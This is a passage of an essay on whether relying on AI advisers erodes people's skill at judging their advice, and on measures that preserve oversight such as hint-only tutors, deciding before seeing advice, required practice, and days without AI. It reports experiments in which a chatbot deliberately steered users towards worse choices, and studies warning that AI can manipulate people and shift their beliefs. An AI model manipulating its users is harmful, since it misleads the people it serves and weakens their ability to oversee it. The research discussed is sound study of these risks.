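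### Support agents during outages

The call-centre workers who stayed faster when their AI assistant broke down were among the 5,172 customer-support agents studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). Many of the agents received an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. With it, they solved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled agents solved about 30 per cent more.

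The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than they had been before they got it. After three months they were clearly faster, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Agents who had often ignored the suggestions were no faster during outages, no matter how long they had used the assistant.

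Agents who relied on the tool more therefore seem to have learned more from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this is because an agent who tries a suggestion, such as pausing to sum up the problem, sees how the customer reacts. The agents' earlier training had been a brief weekly session in which managers often just told them to work faster. The agents also kept practising, because the assistant made no suggestions in 30 to 40 per cent of chats even when it was working, and they adopted only 38 per cent of the suggestions they did get.

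The outage results are less certain than the gains with the assistant running, because outages were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could also measure only how long those chats lasted, so an agent might have been quicker without solving the customer's problem. The most skilled agents followed more suggestions over time even though the quality of their conversations had slightly declined, so they may have relied on the tool too much. In the permit office, the recruit might learn from the adviser while the senior official got a little worse.

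*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts the agents with the high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised the students' practice scores by 48 per cent, but in the exam, without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had AI. Tsipursky suggests that an agent who adapts a reply gets feedback and then handles another case, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. He calls this a hypothesis because neither study tested it directly. It only partly fits the cover-letter experiment, in which people learned just by reading a good example.

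### Who decides that the tool deserves trust?

The Go players and the support agents kept doing the work themselves. The strongest version of the defence is that people don't need to do even that, because they can trust the tool. This is fine for a calculator, since arithmetic problems have definite answers that anyone can check another way. An AI that advises a town on the future of its riverside is reliable only if its advice serves what the town cares about, and someone has to find out whether it does.

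The town could write down what a good decision is and test the adviser against that. But this is value specification, and if the town could do it well enough, it could let the adviser decide alone. Otherwise, it could have people examine some of the recommendations, for which it needs people who can still judge them. Set out as an argument:

1. People can safely stop judging only if they have good reason to think that the advice serves their values.
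2. That reason must come either from a specification of their values or from people who judge the advice.
3. Supporters of amplification turned to it because they doubt that anyone can write a good enough specification.
4. So, by their own reasoning, some people must go on judging.

The argument applies only to the skills people need to tell whether advice is good for them. The official can let the adviser add up floor areas, just as a driver can let GPS choose the route.

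People may also answer that question differently. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) argues that an AI tool carries cultural assumptions that can be foreign to the communities that use it. If they keep relying on such a tool to think for them, their own ways of knowing may come to seem less authoritative. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for future research. A town could have a similar problem on a small scale if its planning department found the adviser very reliable and the boatyard families did not.

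### Can we trust AI the way we trust experts?

The second step is the easiest to dispute. Most people cannot say what makes surgery good or judge an operation, yet they reasonably trust surgeons. They rely on the surgeon's record, on second opinions, and on hospitals and courts that punish bad work. If these checks are enough to justify trusting surgeons, similar ones could justify trusting AI advisers.

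A track record can be excellent evidence when there are many cases and the results come quickly. Suppose independent checkers examine $n$ of the adviser's decisions and find no serious failures. If the cases are independent and resemble future ones, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this record (at 95 per cent confidence) is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Decisions checked, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
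|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 45% |

The town could check 1,000 garage permits within a few years, but it might complete only five riverside plans in a century. Even if all five succeeded, the true failure rate for such plans could still be nearly half. The supplier would also have replaced the adviser many times by then, and one version's record is weaker evidence about the next. Someone would also have to decide whether each plan had succeeded, and that depends on the values people disagree about.

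Competing advisers can help the official before she sees any results. She can ask two AI systems about the same plan and look closely at where they disagree. If each is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.25 per cent. But they may share blind spots, as coding agents can. If a shared blind spot misleads both in 4 per cent of cases, they will be wrong together at least that often. When they disagree, she still needs enough judgment to choose between them.

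The best of these replies is probably that institutions let most people trust a tool while a few specialists keep the skill to examine it, just as passengers rely on engineers to inspect an aircraft. A public inquiry into the riverside plan could also hear directly from the boatyard families, so nobody would need a complete list of the town's values in advance.

This means fewer people need to be able to judge, but some still must. Medical boards can discipline surgeons because some of their members understand surgery. If the planning inspectors who hear appeals all use the same adviser as the official, they may just repeat her mistake. An inquiry also protects the boatyard families less if the people running it read only the adviser's summary of what the families said.

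Human planners don't have good evidence about their twenty-year plans either, so it would be unfair to demand proof from an AI adviser, which might well do better. But on questions like these, nobody can show from results that it does, so people have to examine its reasoning. Slow results also make it harder to train a good adviser, because developers need some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

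### Is offloading to AI different in kind?

Even if people coped well with writing and calculators, AI could be different. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI enables cognitive offloading in a "qualitatively different way" from earlier technologies and could lead to cognitive decline. They also warn that AI can persuade and manipulate people, and that people and AI systems can narrow each other's range of ideas by learning from each other's output. They expect these problems to amplify one another. For example, if the official thinks less for herself, a slanted AI adviser will persuade her more easily, and if her decisions become training data, later advisers may repeat the slant.

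*Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) gives one reason to think AI differs from earlier tools. Those tools supported separate mental functions, while generative AI can explain, combine evidence, compare options and recommend what to do. It can also search, filter and summarise in one step, so people have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also distinguishes handing over a task from handing over a belief. The official who asks for help wording a letter to a café owner has handed over a task. If she asks whether late opening is bad for the town and adopts the answer, she has handed over a belief, which could affect every café application she sees. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that handing over beliefs becomes risky sooner than handing over tasks.

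A calculator also has no effect on what its user wants. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), from Google, cites research suggesting that AI models are starting to influence people's political beliefs and preferences. This matters for trust because a tool that changes what people value also changes the standard they judge it by.

Some of these differences are matters of degree. In TIME (2026), Steven Shaw, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for the point at which "you're just following", but drivers have been doing that with GPS for years. Rulers, like the king in Armstrong's comparison, could hand their thinking to advisers long before computers existed. Now anyone can do this cheaply, for almost any question, many times a day. No experiment has compared years of offloading to AI with years of using older tools, so it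 is not yet known whether AI breaks the earlier pattern. Yang and colleagues think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

### Moral skill

Some judgments seem especially hard to hand over to a tool. Suppose a man has built a ramp for his wheelchair that sticks out too far over the pavement. The rules require him to remove it. An experienced official may know whether to insist or look for an exception, and how to tell him. She probably learned this by handling similar cases and facing the people involved.

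The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of such abilities "moral deskilling" in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character, and that they acquire those skills through practice. A technology that takes over the situations in which they practise could therefore leave them less able to act well. Her examples include automated weapons and robots that care for people. She also thinks technology could improve moral skill. An adviser might do this by pointing out a quiet neighbour the official had overlooked.

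This worry weakens one defence of tools that nobody fully understands. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026), who write mainly about the military, argue that people can use such systems responsibly if they have good character, well-developed judgment and a basic knowledge of what the system does. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss the reasons why the commander should hold back. An experienced commander might see those reasons without being able to turn them into rules. If Wood and Rebera are right, even a very accurate tool is safe only if its users have the skill that Vallor fears they will lose.

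There is little evidence so far on whether they are losing it. Tsipursky, responding to an article that raised a similar concern, writes that researchers have not established that AI causes lasting moral harm, and that to do so they would need to see how people manage once the tool is gone. The town could test its officials every few years by having them decide old hardship cases without the adviser, but it would first have to agree on which decisions showed good judgment.

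## What keeps people able to judge, and how well does it work?

If some people must go on judging the adviser's recommendations, the town has to keep them able to do it. The table lists four ways to do this that researchers or regulators have tried or proposed, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence.

| Measure | Process it mainly works against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that give hints instead of answers | Failure to form skill | A large randomised trial that ended in exams without AI |
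| Deciding before seeing the advice | Automation bias | Smaller experiments with mixed results |
| Required practice and tests | Deskilling, and confidence that outlasts competence | Mostly correlations between recent practice and skill |
| Regular work without AI | Deskilling and failure to form skill | Indirect and mixed |

### A tutor that withholds the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors in a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Students who had practised mathematics with one of them, an ordinary chatbot, scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it.

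In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised on set problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. Some classes practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guided tutor, and some with only their notes and textbook. The guided tutor also ran on GPT-4, but its instructions told it to ask for the student's work first and then give hints, never the full solution. Teachers had also given it a correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem.

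The table adds each tool's estimated effect to the average score of students without AI.

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The guided tutor prevented the loss in exam scores but did not raise them. Its users did 127 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but the estimated difference in the exam was −0.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval roughly −3 to +2). The trial is therefore evidence against both a large benefit and a large harm.

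The two tools differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, so it might have taught students bad methods. They think copying is the better explanation. The chatbot's reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have found easier to catch, lowered practice scores about as much. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" This is good evidence that many of them copied, but a tutor that gave hints without the teachers' solutions would be a cleaner test of whether withholding answers is enough.

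Neither group judged its own learning well. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor thought it had significantly improved their exam results. So a tool can protect people's skill and still leave them overconfident.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports more encouraging results for hints. In its experiment with 274 people, help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17 per cent in mathematics, compared with 1.85 per cent for people with no help. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably due to their comparison groups, because the Turkish students without AI still had their notes and textbook. People can learn from AI hints, but they may not learn more than they would from the materials the hints replace.

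The guided tutor also required teachers to write solutions and likely mistakes for every problem, and students spent 13 per cent longer with it than with the ordinary chatbot. The permit office could build something similar from old files whose outcomes it knows. The recruit would have to say what he noticed on a site plan before getting a hint about the school entrance. But the office couldn't use such a tutor in the same way on a new application, because nobody has yet worked out the answer. The trial also studied students learning a subject, so it doesn't show that a tutor would maintain a senior official's skills.

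### Deciding before seeing the advice

The adviser could instead hide its recommendation until the official has written down her own decision. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people stop and think when they decide.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but missed the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after waiting 30 seconds, clicking a button, or making their own choice, which they could then change. The table shows how well people picked out the main ingredient.

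| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced automation bias, but people still followed about half of the AI's wrong suggestions. They did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

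The designs also did not improve results overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing design. People who were forced to think may have rejected some good advice along with the bad, which matters more when the AI is very accurate.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. Their experiment therefore supports making people pause, but it doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

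People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The forcing designs may also have helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who found the best substitution despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among the rest it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking out the main ingredient, so the evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding thinking is not very strong.

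Later experiments have been less favourable. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people corrected AI-written answers to questions about a company's staff benefits, using a reference document to check them. In some tasks, they had to write their own answer or read the document before seeing the AI's answer. These forcing designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage when the AI had made something up. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted.

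Participants who had to write first on some tasks also used more of the AI's text on tasks without that requirement. Ashktorab and colleagues think these participants were probably making up for the earlier effort. If officials did the same, a strict rule for some tasks could make them more careless on later tasks that it didn't cover.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot steered them towards a worse choice, such as a more expensive hotel with a lower rating.

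| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A warning when it happened | 53.7% |
| The same warning, plus a required written response | 63.0% |

The warning alone made a clear difference. Adding the written response gave no detectable extra benefit, and the two together were not significantly better than no protection. With only 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. *AI Watchdog* also cites earlier work in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias, and a 2026 review, *Who Does What?*, notes that some studies found cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse.

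Warnings did not help in the experiments on biased autocomplete. The successful warning may have worked better because it appeared at the moment of the manipulation, rather than before or after the whole task. But it relied on a second AI system to read every message and recognise the manipulation, so people were partly trading reliance on one tool for reliance on another.

Deciding first could still help the permit office in ways these experiments didn't test. It gives the official practice on a whole file and records what she would have decided alone. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deciding first, and point out that such a record helps with later checks. If someone independently reviews a sample of her first decisions, she can learn how good her unaided judgment is.

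The main drawback is time. At half an hour per file, deciding first on all 40 of the official's Friday permits would take 20 hours. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to help, guided partly by how uncertain the AI is. That would save time but miss cases where the AI is wrong but its uncertainty is low. The office could also add a few files chosen at random. Four would take two hours.

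### Counting shifts and landings

The law already requires practice in some safety-critical jobs. Gan and Gan describe US rules under which a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to normal duty. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days.

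The case for requiring practice is fairly good, because in several studies pilots who had recently flown more by hand flew more accurately. But Gan and Gan note that the evidence they review doesn't isolate the effect of changing the amount of practice on how well people later detect errors unaided. Evidence of that effect would support such a rule most directly.

Meeting a minimum practice requirement also doesn't guarantee skill. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who had made about ten landings in 90 days, roughly three times the US minimum, and some still went outside the licensing limits when the autopilot failed. Tests can also miss weaknesses. Some of Ebbatson's pilots performed weakly soon after passing their annual check.

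Regulators can easily count practice from a rota or a logbook, but to measure judgment they need cases with known answers, people qualified to assess the responses, and a decision about what score is good enough. A shift spent watching a reactor run without problems counts toward the total, but gives the operator little experience of working out why a reading looks wrong.

Required practice in handling abnormal events helps people stay able to judge, if the events vary. Practising a few familiar failures may not help people handle new ones, as Casner and colleagues suggested about pilots.

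The permit office would have the same difficulty if it required ten unaided decisions a quarter, because the official could choose ten easy files, such as garages. It would do better to draw the files at random, include some difficult ones, and have a colleague discuss her decisions with her afterwards. It could also plant errors in some files. These additions would take more work than counting decisions, but they would give her feedback, and seeing her results might correct any overconfidence.

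The rule for returning reactor operators may also help with situation awareness. Forty supervised hours give an operator time to regain skill and to learn what has changed at the plant. An official coming back from six months' leave might need a week to learn what the town has approved, even if she can still read a site plan as well as before.

Practice takes the least extra time when it is also useful work. A reactor operator's required shifts help run the plant, but once the adviser handles routine permits, every file the official decides alone takes longer than it needs to. Simulated cases are an alternative. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that an organization still has to check, for each task, whether such exercises cover the range of cases people meet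 in real work.

### Regular days without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who supervise AI agents regularly do the underlying task themselves, and that employers rotate them between work with and without AI. They also suggest breaks and shorter shifts to limit fatigue. Scheduling these measures helps because a tired person may not notice that she is tired. Similarly, an official who has begun to trust an AI adviser too much may not choose to work without it, but her manager can switch it off one day a week.

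Their paper proposes these measures but doesn't report a trial of them. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The customer-support agents whose AI assistant made no suggestions in a third or more of their chats still became faster without it. The Polish doctors had frequent days without their AI detector, but their unaided detection rate still declined. If the AI caused that decline, alternating days was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors did no worse after their AI was gone, which fits the idea that a longer break might work better, though the two studies differ in other ways.

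What people do on those days probably matters too. An official who postpones the difficult files until Thursday gets little practice on Wednesday. She also learns less if nobody tells her which of Wednesday's decisions were poor. A regular day without AI therefore has the same weakness as a minimum number of landings, and the same additions would improve it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that employers could watch for signs of declining oversight, such as faster reviews with no change in approval rates. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Once officials know that quick approvals look bad, some may leave a file open longer before signing it.

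### Can a learning mode do the same job?

Some commercial assistants offer a learning mode that asks questions and gives hints. Switching on this mode is much easier than writing a tutor for every problem, and the mode could help a recruit learn something he would otherwise just look up.

The Turkish trial offers some support for the idea, but its guided tutor differed from a typical learning mode in two ways that may have mattered. Teachers had given it the correct solution to every problem, whereas a general assistant has to work out the answer itself. The students also couldn't switch to an ordinary chatbot, because their laptops opened only the tutor's website and staff watched the room, but an official with 40 files to finish can turn a learning mode off.

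Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research, concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without guidance or other safeguards. Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, so it benefits from the view that better design solves the problem, but it also has a reason to play the problem down. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor barred from giving answers could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning. That is useful, but it isn't the same as getting better at solving problems alone.

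Neither of these tests whether a commercial learning mode improves unaided performance. To show that it does, a supplier would have to test people after taking the tool away, as Bastani and colleagues did. User ratings wouldn't be enough, since the Turkish students thought the guided tutor had improved their exam results when it hadn't. Usage records wouldn't settle it either. The programmers who asked for explanations while learning Trio scored well, but they had chosen to ask, so the explanations may not be why they did well.

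### Who pays for the practice?

All of these measures take time now to protect an ability that people may need later. If the official decides ten files a month without the adviser, at half an hour each instead of three minutes, this takes an extra 4.5 hours a month, or 54 a year. In the earlier example, a practised official corrected 12 of a good adviser's 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and an unpractised one corrected 2. If ten files a month were enough to make that difference, and the town decided 1,000 permits a year, each extra correction would take about five and a half hours of practice. In a year with 50 errors, it would take about two hours.

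That looks worthwhile if a wrongly approved building takes weeks to put right. But nobody knows whether ten files a month would be enough, and the official also needs time to use her skill on the ordinary files. If she still has three minutes for each, she may miss the same errors however well practised she is.

Practice often burdens people who don't benefit from it. Applicants wait a little longer this month so that the town makes fewer mistakes during a failure that may come in five years. The recruit's manager gets less work from him while he learns, and another employer may benefit if the recruit leaves. The official may find the work slower and less pleasant than signing a list. If the town judges her by how many permits she issues, practice will also make her look worse at her job.

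Suppliers have little reason to protect officials' judgment either. An adviser that asks for the official's decision first will probably seem more awkward than a competitor that just gives its recommendation, and the meal experiment suggests that people may like it less even when it protects them. The town would therefore have to ask for that feature when it buys the adviser, and set aside the time officials need to use it.
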